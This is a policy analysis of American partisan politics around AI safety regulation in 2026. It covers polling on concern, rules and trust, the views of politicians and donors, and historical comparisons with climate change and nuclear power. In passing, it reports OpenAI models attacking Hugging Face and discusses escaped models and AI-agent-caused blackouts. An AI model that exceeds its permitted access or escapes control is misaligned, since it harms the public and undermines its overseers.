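Politicians on both sides have built organisations around this view. Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat, lead Public First, the network of super PACs that favours stronger safeguards. Carson says in Raw Story's *'Transcends party labels'* that the issue crosses party lines. UnHerd (2025) describes an alliance against the technology lobby that includes Newsom as well as Bannon, DeSantis and Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas. It places Andreessen and Horowitz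 on the other side, as "single-issue donors" who will fund a candidate of any party who shares their view of technology. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that during the fight over the 2025 moratorium, Senator Blackburn's compromise with Cruz failed after Bannon and others contacted her office in outrage, so industry was not the only group that could lobby Republicans effectively.

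Foreign comparisons also support this view. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* points out that Britain's AI bill has stalled even though 89% of Britons want an independent AI regulator with real powers, and that the European Union has delayed and trimmed its AI Act. Neither has America's two parties, so something other than the quarrel between Republicans and Democrats must be able to stall strong rules. It could be lobbying, but it could also be fear of falling behind or the difficulty of writing rules for a technology that changes so quickly.

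Politicians' own statements suggest that a few rich men are not the whole explanation for the partisan divide over AI. NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* reports "strikingly partisan" results. Tom McClintock, a California Republican, wrote that the less government was involved, the better. Troy Downing of Montana said that Democrats wanted "a heavier hand in regulation" and that he did not. Donors may reward such opinions, but Republicans held similar views on regulation long before AI companies had money to spend.

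If voters mostly agree, as this view holds, households and local officials of both parties should be willing to follow emergency orders. But a president who drops a signing ceremony after a few phone calls might also drop a shutdown order, and in an emergency the callers would include executives whose products were about to be shut down.

### A visible emergency would override party lines

People can treat AI risk as a partisan issue while the danger is abstract. A regional blackout in January would be harder to argue about, because Republicans and Democrats would both lose electricity. Political scientists use the term "rally effect" for a rise in support for leaders, often across party lines, at the start of a crisis. If an AI emergency produced one, the usual distrust might weaken just when the president needed help from governors and companies.

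The president would also not need Congress at the start, because the first steps in an AI emergency are executive decisions. Alexander Hamilton defended a single executive in 1788 partly because one person can decide and act faster than a group. In June 2026, Trump banned two Anthropic models without needing a vote. If the parties unite when the danger is visible, and the president can act before they do, party division should matter little in the hours when delay does the most harm.

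Some evidence suggests that this administration can change its mind quickly. When the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI in June 2025, Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Less than a year later, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* compares the administration's mood at the time to "a mild panic". Officials who had scoffed at safety tests wanted them once the models looked dangerous enough, even without a disaster. But changing course within one party's administration is easier than getting Democrats and Republicans to trust each other.

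Some emergencies would be invisible to the public. If someone stole a model's weights, voters would have only the government's word that it had happened. Even a blackout can have several explanations. One party might blame a foreign attack and the other a careless company, and each might be partly right.

A president who acts alone can also lose support later. In the discussion under *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, one participant thinks that issuing Biden's 2023 order without Congress made it harder to pass the further laws that safety required. Another replies that the order was still worthwhile, because a company that has to report bad results has a strong reason to avoid them. Both could be right, and in an emergency the same problem would arise much faster. The president might get the shutdown in an hour and then need votes in Congress for the money to repair the damage.

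*Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?* questions whether the government could cope even if Trump and Newsom agreed completely, and cites the federal handling of COVID-19. A country can unite behind its leaders and still lack the staff, plans or technical knowledge to carry out their orders.

### The alarm is overstated and control is the greater danger

The Trump administration and civil libertarians both see danger in government control of AI, for different reasons. Civil libertarians can accept that AI is dangerous, but they fear what a government would do with the powers it assumed to deal with that danger.

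**The administration's case.** Sacks has made it more fully than anyone else, in posts and interviews over more than a year.

1. Predictions of disaster have a poor record.
2. The companies that spread the alarm would profit from the rules they ask for.
3. China will not slow down, so American delay hands it the lead.
4. Developers understand their systems best and can make them safe without government permission.

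On this view, government control over the release of AI models would therefore do more harm than the dangers it is supposed to prevent.

Sacks wrote in August 2025 that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". According to Fortune (2025), his reasons were that AI had not spiralled out of control and that vigorous competition was preventing a few companies from controlling it. This was a defensible reading of the evidence at the time, eleven months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

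His charge about profit is more specific. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). On a podcast in March 2026 he described the result he feared, a "permissioning regime" in which a company would have to go to Washington before releasing a model or selling advanced chips anywhere in the world (MRC Free Speech America, 2026). He allowed that Anthropic might be acting from ideology, but thought the effect on new companies would be the same.

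By August, Sacks was saying that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI". The Department of Motor Vehicles, where Americans get their driving licences, is known for slow queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, reports Amodei's reply. He thought that libertarians in Silicon Valley expected all regulation to end in capture by industry, while people elsewhere expected it to restrain corporate power. He thought both views were too simple, because the result depended on what the rules contained. He said Anthropic tried hard to propose rules that would slow down the leading companies, including itself.

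Republican senators have made the same charge in plainer terms. Cruz told Raw Story he saw "an awful lot of what appeared to be rent-seeking", meaning companies wanted the government to protect their profits. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) also quotes Rick Scott of Florida, who recalled that when he was governor, businesses asked him for regulation because they wanted no competition. Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether AI companies were creating demand for their own security products. He opposed a slowdown because China was not slowing down, but he wanted companies to put their engineering effort into safety.

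The suspicion extends beyond the right. Bristow and colleagues note that talk of extinction can help large companies by making their products sound powerful and by encouraging burdensome rules that keep out competitors. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, Stoller (2026), a critic of monopolies, regards letting AI's builders decide how they are governed as a more immediate danger than machines destroying humanity. That objection applies equally to letting the companies police themselves, as Sacks and Speaker Johnson would prefer.

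Trump made the case about China most forcefully in December 2025, when he announced that he would override state laws. In a post quoted by Raw Story's *'Destroyed in its infancy!' Trump makes major AI policy announcement*, he wrote that America needed "only One Rulebook" and would lose its lead if companies needed approval from 50 states. The resulting order, quoted in Fortune (2026), called for companies to be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". Sacks opposes government ownership as well as regulation. Fortune reports that in June 2026 he called Bernie Sanders's proposal for the government to take equity in AI companies a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalising them.

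When AI leaders asked for a slowdown in September, Sacks told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic." He said AI developers were responsible for making sure their technology is safe (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose warning helped start the alarm (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

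Most of these arguments concern licensing and are weaker against an emergency power. Licensing burdens every new company every year, whether or not anything goes wrong, while a power to halt an escaped model burdens nobody until an official uses it, and then mainly the company that lost control. A three-day halt would also shorten America's lead over China by only about three days. The argument about China is much stronger against an open-ended pause, particularly one that officials would find embarrassing to lift.

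**The civil-liberties case.** On this view, a government with emergency powers over AI could do more lasting harm than the incident that prompted them. Governments often keep such powers after the emergency has passed and find new uses for them. AI systems now carry private conversations, journalism and much ordinary work, so officials who can inspect or switch off a model have power over a large part of people's lives. The evidence for an order may be secret, and the officials who issue the order may be the only people who can check that evidence.

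Trump's record gives this argument some support. His 2025 order on ideological bias and the brief 2026 ban on two Anthropic models were separate measures, but a president who objects to a model's politics could use a power like the ban against it. The company might have to obey for days before a judge heard the case. Republicans could imagine a Democratic president doing the same to xAI.

The Brennan Center, a legal institute that works on civil liberties, raised a related concern about the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. It argued that patriotic talk of a race with China risked "stifling legitimate oversight by casting it as unpatriotic". It was defending the states' right to regulate, which put it on the opposite side from Sacks. The warning also applies to emergencies, when a legislator who asks to see the evidence may look disloyal.

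Some AI safety advocates would openly trade away liberties. Meer's opinion piece *When AI meets politics* suggests that they could offer AI companies weaker privacy laws in return for safety rules. It notes that governments have weakened privacy for years in the name of safety from terrorists, and treats this as a precedent to follow. Civil libertarians would cite the same history as a reason to refuse.

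A few people who think AI could kill everyone share the concern about power. They expect the disaster to begin with a small group using AI to dominate everyone else, and they fear that laws reserving advanced AI for governments and a few large companies would help such a group.

The two cases call for different safeguards. Sacks's argument applies most to routine licensing and least to a brief, rarely used power to halt a model. Civil libertarians have more to fear from that emergency power, because an official can use it quickly, secretly and against a single company, whereas a licensing agency has to publish its rules and apply them to everyone.

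### Party conflict is useful

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in the mid-20th century that open conflict between parties is how ordinary people get a say in decisions that interest groups would otherwise settle in private. Several writers on the left make a similar argument about AI, though they are also thinking about how to win elections.

1. Congress seldom acts on a subject until party leaders see an advantage in it.
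2. Leaders see an advantage when voters can tell the parties apart.
3. A bill that offends nobody in either party will do little, and the AI industry will probably accept it for that reason.

On this reasoning, people who want strong AI laws should be pleased when a party takes up their cause.

The Nation (2025) saw a "tremendous opportunity" for Democrats to use the backlash against AI as a wedge issue, one that divides the other party's supporters from its leaders. It hoped to win back working-class voters who had lost patience with Trump. The New Republic's *Wedge Issues* also thought AI could return Democrats to power if they dared to oppose some of the country's richest companies. Flaherty, a Democratic strategist, went further in AlterNet's *Democrats ignoring 'biggest political issue' of 2028 race* and wanted the party to "monopolize" AI as an issue before the 2028 election. Common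 Dreams urged Democrats to lead on AI while Trump's closeness to Silicon Valley was troubling his own supporters.

Nathan Sanders and Schneier take a milder position. They too want AI to become an electoral issue so that voters can hold politicians to account, but they invite candidates of either party to take it up. They blame the industry for the lack of regulation, which is consistent with seeing an election fight as the remedy.

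The strategists have a harder time being consistent. A wedge issue works only while many Republican voters disagree with Republican leaders about it. If Democrats make AI their issue, some of those voters will change parties, but others may decide that worrying about AI is something Democrats do. Flaherty's monopoly on the issue would then cause the partisan sorting that Bristow and colleagues fear.

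Strong proposals also do not always come from one party. In June 2026 Democrats in Congress were divided between compromise, such as Trahan's draft with a Republican, and much more sweeping rules. Mollenkamp reports in *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* that even the most progressive ideas had potential Republican support. Hawley, who is very conservative, wants federal tests of advanced AI. People who believe that consensus must produce weak law may be looking only at what party leaders negotiate.

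Leicht objects to building a mass movement at all. In the subtitle of his newsletter essay "Don't Build An AI Safety Movement", he warns that the field is "summoning spirits it cannot control". An organisation that recruits people through anger about data centres or lost jobs will struggle to keep them focused on runaway models, or to make concessions on their behalf.

Conflict could still help by exposing warnings that the president ignored, a benefit that people who favour it seldom mention. An opposition party has a strong motive to look for such warnings, and its committees can question officials whom the president's own party would leave alone. This would probably help most before an emergency, when there is time to fix what the committees find, and in the inquiry afterwards. During the emergency, a party that has campaigned against the president's handling of AI would find it awkward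 to urge its supporters to do as he asks.

### The facts in dispute

The five groups differ partly over values, such as how much liberty a person should give up for safety, which polls can't settle. But much of their disagreement depends on five questions that evidence can help to answer.

1. How wide is the gap between the parties? If their voters want nearly the same things, the people to worry about are leaders and donors. The answer may depend on whether pollsters ask about regulation in general or about a shutdown order. Legislators need separate attention, because an emergency law depends on their votes.

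2. Will the gap harden? Jacobson and colleagues think that cooperation may erode unless politicians work to preserve it. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 18*, gives a reason to doubt that the parties will divide neatly. He thinks American politics now sets populists against cosmopolitans, with education as the best predictor of who belongs where, and that AI splits both parties because each contains some of both. Bernie Sanders's supporters, for instance, are populists in a mostly cosmopolitan party. If Saunders is right, party leaders who take a firm line on AI will keep running into rebels on their own side.

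3. Do emergencies close the gap, and for how long? A rally that lasted a week would cover a shutdown and the first repairs, but a compensation bill might take months. It also matters whether people rally when the damage is invisible, or when they blame the president for it.

4. Does party division actually cause delay? A government can be slow because its officials lack legal powers or technical staff, because a company hid what it knew, or because executives talked the president out of acting. To blame the parties, an investigator would have to find a decision that waited on one of them, or an order that people resisted because of who gave it. Delay in a country whose parties agree about AI would point to some other cause.

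5. Can institutions work even if the parties distrust each other? Congress could write emergency powers in advance, with limits that each party would accept in the other's hands, and experts chosen by both could check the evidence. If such arrangements hold up under pressure, the country can afford a good deal of party conflict over AI. If politicians ignore or dismantle them as soon as they become inconvenient, persuading the parties to agree becomes much more urgent.

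## How far voters and legislators disagree about AI

In 2026 most Republican voters wanted more regulation of AI, as did a larger majority of Democrats. The parties were much further apart on whether they trusted the people who would do the regulating. Headlines about "views on AI" tend to combine these subjects, so it is easy to find one poll in which the parties seem to agree and another from the same month in which they seem sharply divided. Concern about AI, support for regulation, trust in regulators and opinions of AI companies are easier to understand separately.

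### Concern

In 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI's growing presence in daily life, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing*. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 percentage points more likely than Democrats to say this.

Democrats and Republicans differ more on stronger worries about AI. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans in that poll thought AI was developing too quickly. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in a poll taken on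 18–21 September.

The gap between Republicans and Democrats on concern about AI ranges from 1 to 24 points, probably because the questions pick up different levels of concern. A mildly uneasy Republican and a very worried Democrat would give Pew the same answer, but only the Democrat is likely to call the risks "very serious".

Democrats and Republicans hardly differ on the risk of losing control of AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and Labow adds that the shares were similar in both parties. In early October, Reuters/Ipsos found that 62% of registered voters worried that AI might escape control and endanger humanity's future, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).

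### Rules

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey by a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, is the most detailed source on AI rules. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes from a Democratic-leaning polling project. The Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* describes a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) gives results from Gallup. *Trump and AI* (2026) is an online poll that started the day after Trump's "hoax" posts.

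| Poll | Dates and sample | What respondents favoured | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026, 1,320 adults | Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in 商傳媒 | Six days to 5 October 2026, registered voters | Stricter government regulation | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| Navigator Research | October 2026 | More regulation | 74% | 61% | 13 |
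| AI Policy Institute, in Star-Telegram | June 2026 | Formal government review of the most advanced models before wide release | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| Gallup, in Public Citizen | September 2025, adults | Rules for AI safety and data security, even if development is slower | 88% | 79% | 9 |
| *Trump and AI* | 15–16 September 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Safety as a higher priority than innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 |

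A majority of Republicans took the pro-safety or pro-regulation side in every poll, including those whose sponsors had no stake in the answer. The partisan gap is widest on questions about government regulation in general and narrowest on those about safety. Many Republicans dislike regulation of any industry, and answering the Annenberg question can also mean criticising a government run by their own party. This explanation is consistent with the results, but six polls by different organisations can't prove it.

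Wording about China matters even more, because voters will accept slower progress but many object to China taking the lead. Balara (2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters preferred a careful approach to AI, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. But when RMG Research told 1,000 registered voters in March 2026 that strict rules might allow China to become the world leader, 33% chose strict rules and 43% chose limited regulation (Napolitan News, 2026).

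A Politico poll in September found that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead, according to *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026).

### Trust in the people who would regulate

Tech Brew also reports that in 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the US government to regulate AI effectively. By contrast, 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to do so.

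The American figures depend heavily on who is president. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares what share of each party has little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI.

| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 (Biden president) | 70% | 54% |
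| February 2026 (Trump president) | 61% | 74% |

Republicans went from being 16 points more sceptical than Democrats to 13 points less. If a Democrat wins in 2028, the figures will probably flip again. (The 61% does not show that Republicans lost faith after 2025, when 54% expressed trust, because Pew worded the two questions differently.)

Republicans also trusted Trump less on AI than in general. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy, while 18% disapproved and 42% weren't sure. Although 73% of Republicans put safety first, only 28% thought Trump did. The Republicans who were unsure about his handling of AI are the people most likely to take a cue from him in an emergency.

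Among Democrats, 4% approved of Trump's AI policy and 86% disapproved. They might still accept an order from him to halt a dangerous model, since 63% of them thought he put innovation ahead of safety and a halt would be closer to what they wanted from him. They would be harder to convince if he assured them that a model was safe to switch back on.

Experts independent of both government and the AI industry might be able to speak to both sides. Navigator Research found that Americans trusted these experts most to regulate AI. In the Gallup poll, 72% wanted such experts to test AI products.

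### Which party voters prefer

In September 2026, two pollsters appeared to disagree about which party had the advantage on AI. A New York Times/Siena poll published on 15 September put Republicans ahead, 42% to 40%. According to Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026), AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans led. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a "significant advantage" among 1,074 likely voters.

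Part of the disagreement comes from sampling error. The Times/Siena poll surveyed 1,503 likely voters. In a sample of that size, a lead must be nearly 5 points before sampling error is an unlikely explanation, so the poll is better evidence of a tie than of a Republican lead.

Timing may explain some of the rest. The Times/Siena interviews must have been complete or nearly complete when Trump published his posts on 14 September. Rasmussen interviewed people on 16, 17 and 20 September, after the posts and the coverage of them. A general bias towards Democrats is an unlikely explanation, since Rasmussen's results have more often leaned Republican.

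Two later polls suggest that the answers a poll offers also affect its results. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), published on 29 September, registered voters preferred Democrats on AI by 42% to 29%. The Democratic share was almost the same as in the Times/Siena poll, but the Republican share was 13 points lower, and 29% of voters saw no difference or had no opinion. AP-NORC let people answer that they trusted neither party, and 39% did, while 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better on AI.

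These results are equally consistent with voters leaving the Republicans after the posts, mostly to become undecided, and with a public that never had a firm preference and whose answers changed with the options pollsters offered. NBC News had found as early as March that voters trusted neither party to handle AI, according to The Washington Times (2026). No pollster published results for the same party question from both before and after 14 September, which would have settled the matter.

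### Companies and leaders

Republicans' opinions of most AI companies have improved while Democrats' have worsened. In a yearly ranking of corporate reputations by Axios and the Harris Poll, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Pew found a similar change for American companies in general. Between 2024 and 2026, the share with little or no confidence that these companies will develop and use AI responsibly fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats.

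Anthropic is the exception, with a reputation score that differed by only 1 point between the parties in 2026, even though it had quarrelled with the Trump administration over the military use of its models. It ranked 15th overall, against OpenAI's 68th. Both parties might therefore consider a warning from Anthropic more fairly than one from OpenAI. However, these scores reflect opinions of a brand, and Republican leaders have since spent months accusing Anthropic of scaremongering.

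### Comparison with immigration and climate

In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adults whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 election, would have done a better or worse job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought she would have done better, according to *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026). This 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. On AI regulation, 22% of each party thought the two would have done about the same, compared with 7% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans on immigration.

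AI was less partisan than immigration, but the parties still differed by 65 points when the question named two politicians. In the same survey, they differed by only 24 points on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI.

Immigration also matters far more to Republican voters than to Democratic voters. In an August poll of 1,215 adults (Ipsos, 2026), 18% of Republicans and 2% of Democrats named it as the country's most important problem. The results had no separate category for AI. Many voters have an opinion about AI regulation but would not change their vote over it, so politicians can ignore that opinion fairly safely.

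Climate change has divided the parties' voters much more than AI rules have. In each of Pew's yearly surveys from 2019 to 2024, the share calling climate change a top priority for the government was more than 40 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. Some of that division already appears in views on AI's environmental effects. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans wanted to limit the building of data centres, a gap of 26 points, compared with 19 on AI regulation. AP-NORC found that Democrats cared more about AI's environmental harm and Republicans more about competition with countries such as China.

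Republicans object more to data centres near their own homes. In UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), 52% of Republicans opposed one in their community and 18% supported it.

### Whether Republicans moved after the "hoax" posts

A panel, in which pollsters interview the same people more than once, gives the best data for detecting a change. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. Those interviews ended two months before the posts, and no pollster appears to have interviewed the same Republicans before and after them.

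| Annenberg surveys | Feb–March 2026 | June–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI: Democrats | 77% | 80% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI: Republicans | 53% | 58% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area: Democrats | 57% | 69% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area: Republicans | 39% | 54% |

Each round included just over 500 Republicans, so changes smaller than about 8 points could plausibly be due to chance. The 5-point rise in Republican support for regulation could therefore be noise, but the 15-point rise in opposition to data centres almost certainly isn't. On both questions, the parties moved in the same direction and the gap between them narrowed slightly, whereas partisan sorting would have widened it.

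The evidence for the period after the posts comes only from separate polls. Republican support for more or stricter regulation was 61% in both the Reuters/Ipsos and Navigator polls in October, within the range of 58% to 64% from the two summer polls. Among all likely voters, Rasmussen found that support for regulation rose from 61% in March to 64% after the posts. The polls show no sign that Republicans rushed to agree with Trump, though differences in wording could hide a drop of several points.

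Trump did not gain much either. A UMass poll in September found that 57% of Americans thought he had handled AI poorly, up 7 points since March. In a November Reuters/Ipsos poll, 56% of registered voters disapproved of his handling of AI and 26% approved, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

This is mildly encouraging for people who worry about party cues, but it was a weak test because Trump mocked the danger without asking his supporters to oppose any particular bill or order, and several prominent Republicans contradicted him within days.

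### Legislators and local officials

Political scientists usually measure division among legislators by their recorded votes, and Congress has held few on AI. Senators voted 99–1 against the moratorium on state AI laws, but for several different reasons. The House passed the Take It Down Act by 409 to 2 in 2025, but that law deals with intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes. A legislator could support it without wanting the government to be able to shut down a model.

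Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) describes interviews by the news channel MS NOW in which more than a dozen Republican members of Congress said they took AI's risks seriously. Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America". John Kennedy of Louisiana worried about "the Terminator risk", that AI systems might become something like an independent species and stop working for people. Representative Ralph Norman of South Carolina, who usually stays close to Trump, did not think the concerns were a hoax. Speaker Johnson defended Trump, saying the president had meant only that predictions of everyone dying within ten years were false.

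A dozen is a small share of the roughly 270 Republicans then in Congress, and members who disagreed with Trump may have been more eager to talk. Their comments are also compatible with the "strikingly partisan" answers NOTUS collected from members of Congress, because a Republican can believe that AI is dangerous and still think federal regulation would make things worse. Bipartisan sponsorship, such as Hawley's bill with Blumenthal, is stronger evidence because it commits a Republican to supporting a specific federal power, though a few sponsors aren't enough to pass a bill.

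Local politicians also share worries about AI but disagree over remedies. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships, with 524 respondents in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and 504 in 2023, after it. Republican support for government regulation of AI rose from 43% to 68%, and Democratic support from 75% to 84%, narrowing the gap from 32 points to 16. Officials from the two parties expected similar harms and benefits from AI in most areas, but Democrats supported more of the policies to address them.

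The survey predates Biden's executive order and everything Trump has done about AI since, so the gap may have changed. It also found that 52% of the officials did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought it unlikely that they would have to make any in the next few years. Some of these officials would be running water systems and opening shelters in a blackout caused by AI agents, and their lack of preparation could slow them down more than their party affiliation would.

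### Who is right about the obstacle

Majorities of voters in both parties want AI regulation, as Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier say. They blame its failure on the alliance between Trump and the AI industry, but the polls do not show that donors and executives are the reason. Around 4 in 10 Republican voters do not say they want more rules, and if those voters are unusually active in primaries, a Republican legislator could oppose regulation without encouragement from donors.

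Bristow and colleagues fear that the whole debate over AI will become partisan. By October 2026, trust in government had split along party lines, but voters' views on AI rules had not. Trust matters more when officials need people to act within hours and cannot show them the evidence.

None of these pollsters asked whether people would accept an emergency order to shut down a widely used AI model. A pollster could find out by telling half the sample that a Democratic president had given the order and the other half that a Republican had. Until someone runs such a poll, a partisan gap anywhere between the 7 points on putting safety first and the 65 points on Harris and Trump is plausible.

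## Why some technologies divided the parties and others did not

In 1990 Republicans and Democrats were almost equally worried about global warming. By 2010 the issue divided them more than health care, terrorism or illegal immigration did. A small gap can grow this much, but often it doesn't. The Senate approved the treaty that protects the ozone layer with no votes against, and in 2016 Republicans and Democrats were equally suspicious of genetically modified food. In recent polls on AI regulation and safety, the gap between the parties' voters ranged from 7 to 22 points. It could widen as the gap on global warming did, or it could stay about the same.

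### Climate change

Global warming gained wide public attention in the hot summer of 1988, when neither party was yet identified with the issue. George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president that year, promised to act on the greenhouse effect. In 1997 senators of both parties voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries.

*A Cooling Climate for Change?* (Guber, 2013) tracks voters' environmental concern through Gallup polls of about 900 people each from 1990, 2000 and 2010. Respondents said how much they worried about six environmental problems, from polluted rivers to global warming, and Guber combined their answers into a score from 0 to 18. She then estimated how much a person's politics changed the score, holding age, education, income, race and sex constant.

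| | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted difference between a conservative Republican and a liberal Democrat (points out of 18) | 1.0 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| Share of the variation in worry that politics and personal traits explain together | 2% | 5% | 16% |

The difference between the parties doubled in each decade. Supporters of both parties changed their views, but not equally on every question. Between 1998 and 2008, the share of Democrats who thought global warming had already begun rose from 46% to 76%, while the Republican share fell from 47% to 41%. Republicans were the first to diverge on worry about the environment, and by 2010 the average score had fallen well below its 2000 level. Guber cites a Pew finding that the share of Americans who saw solid evidence of global warming fell from 77% to 59% in the few years to 2010, mainly because Republicans had grown more sceptical.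 Gallup interviewed different people each time, so some of the widening may have come from people changing parties.

The parties' leaders took longer to separate. Jaffe (2018) notes that leading Republicans and Democrats still agreed in 2008 about what the research implied, and John McCain, the Republican candidate for president, campaigned that year for a cap on emissions. A cap would have raised costs for coal, oil and electricity companies and for everyone who bought fuel. The House passed one in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, with only eight Republicans in favour.

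This order of events does not fit well with the idea that Republican voters simply copied Republican leaders, because voters were far apart before the leaders had finished dividing. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, suggest that Republican voters were instead reacting against Democrats. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism and used software to track which politicians appeared in news coverage of climate change. Scepticism, including among Republicans, moved with the cues from politicians in that coverage, especially those from Democrats. An experiment on 3,000 Americans added some evidence that the cues affected scepticism. On this account, Al Gore, the Democratic former vice president whose film *An Inconvenient Truth* won an Oscar in 2007, put Republicans off the climate cause by being its most famous advocate.

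Many activists and researchers instead blame the partisan divide over climate change on a long campaign of misinformation by industry and conservative groups. Merkley and Stecula reply in the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* that there is little evidence the campaign reached the public directly. But it could have influenced voters indirectly by persuading the Republican politicians they listened to. Meyer (2018) shows that those politicians mattered by comparing states where a Republican barely won the governorship with states where one barely lost, which should otherwise be similar. A Republican victory made Republican residents about 11 to 16 percentage points less likely to believe in global warming and had no such effect on Democrats. Republicans seem to have responded to both parties' leaders.

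In 2010, the parties were further apart on global warming among people who said they understood it well. Democrats in this group worried about it much more than other Democrats, while Republicans in this group worried less than other Republicans. Guber concludes that people learn their party's position as they learn about the subject. Another possible explanation is that people who follow politics closely are both more partisan and more confident in their knowledge.

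The forum post *AI scares and changing public beliefs* cites Guber and takes this as a warning. It urges AI safety advocates to listen more and avoid overstating their certainty while the public's views are still loose and don't follow party lines. The advice is sensible, but it concerns how advocates speak. The climate evidence suggests that an advocate's party, such as Gore's being a Democrat, matters at least as much.

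### Nuclear power

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident is the closest precedent here for an AI emergency, because a complicated machine went wrong, experts were unsure what it was doing and officials had to decide within days whether to evacuate people. President Carter, a Democrat who had trained in nuclear engineering in the Navy, toured the plant on 1 April with Pennsylvania's Republican governor, Dick Thornburgh.

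The Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 quickly reduced public support for nuclear power. In CBS News/New York Times polls, 69% of Americans approved of building more nuclear plants in July 1977, and 46% did in April 1979. The parties divided more slowly. Powerful Democrats in Congress had long supported nuclear power, but a protest movement against it had grown on the left during the 1970s. Jerry Brown, California's Democratic governor, spoke at the movement's march in Washington in May 1979. By the summer of 1980, Democrats had promised in their platform to retire nuclear plants as alternatives became available, while Republicans had called for more plants in theirs. Electricity companies and their customers would have paid for a move away from nuclear power, as they paid for the expensive safety changes that followed the accident.

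Three Mile Island did not divide the parties by itself. It strengthened a movement that already had a home in one of them.

The division over nuclear power has since narrowed in Congress. In 2024, 67% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats told Pew they favoured more nuclear plants, but that same year the Senate voted 88 to 2 for a bill to speed up the licensing of new reactors. Climate change had given Democrats a reason to want carbon-free power. A split between parties can narrow when one of them has a new reason to change its position, although in this case it took more than 40 years.

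### Ozone and genetically modified food

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to cut production. The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol on 14 March 1988 by 83 votes to 0.

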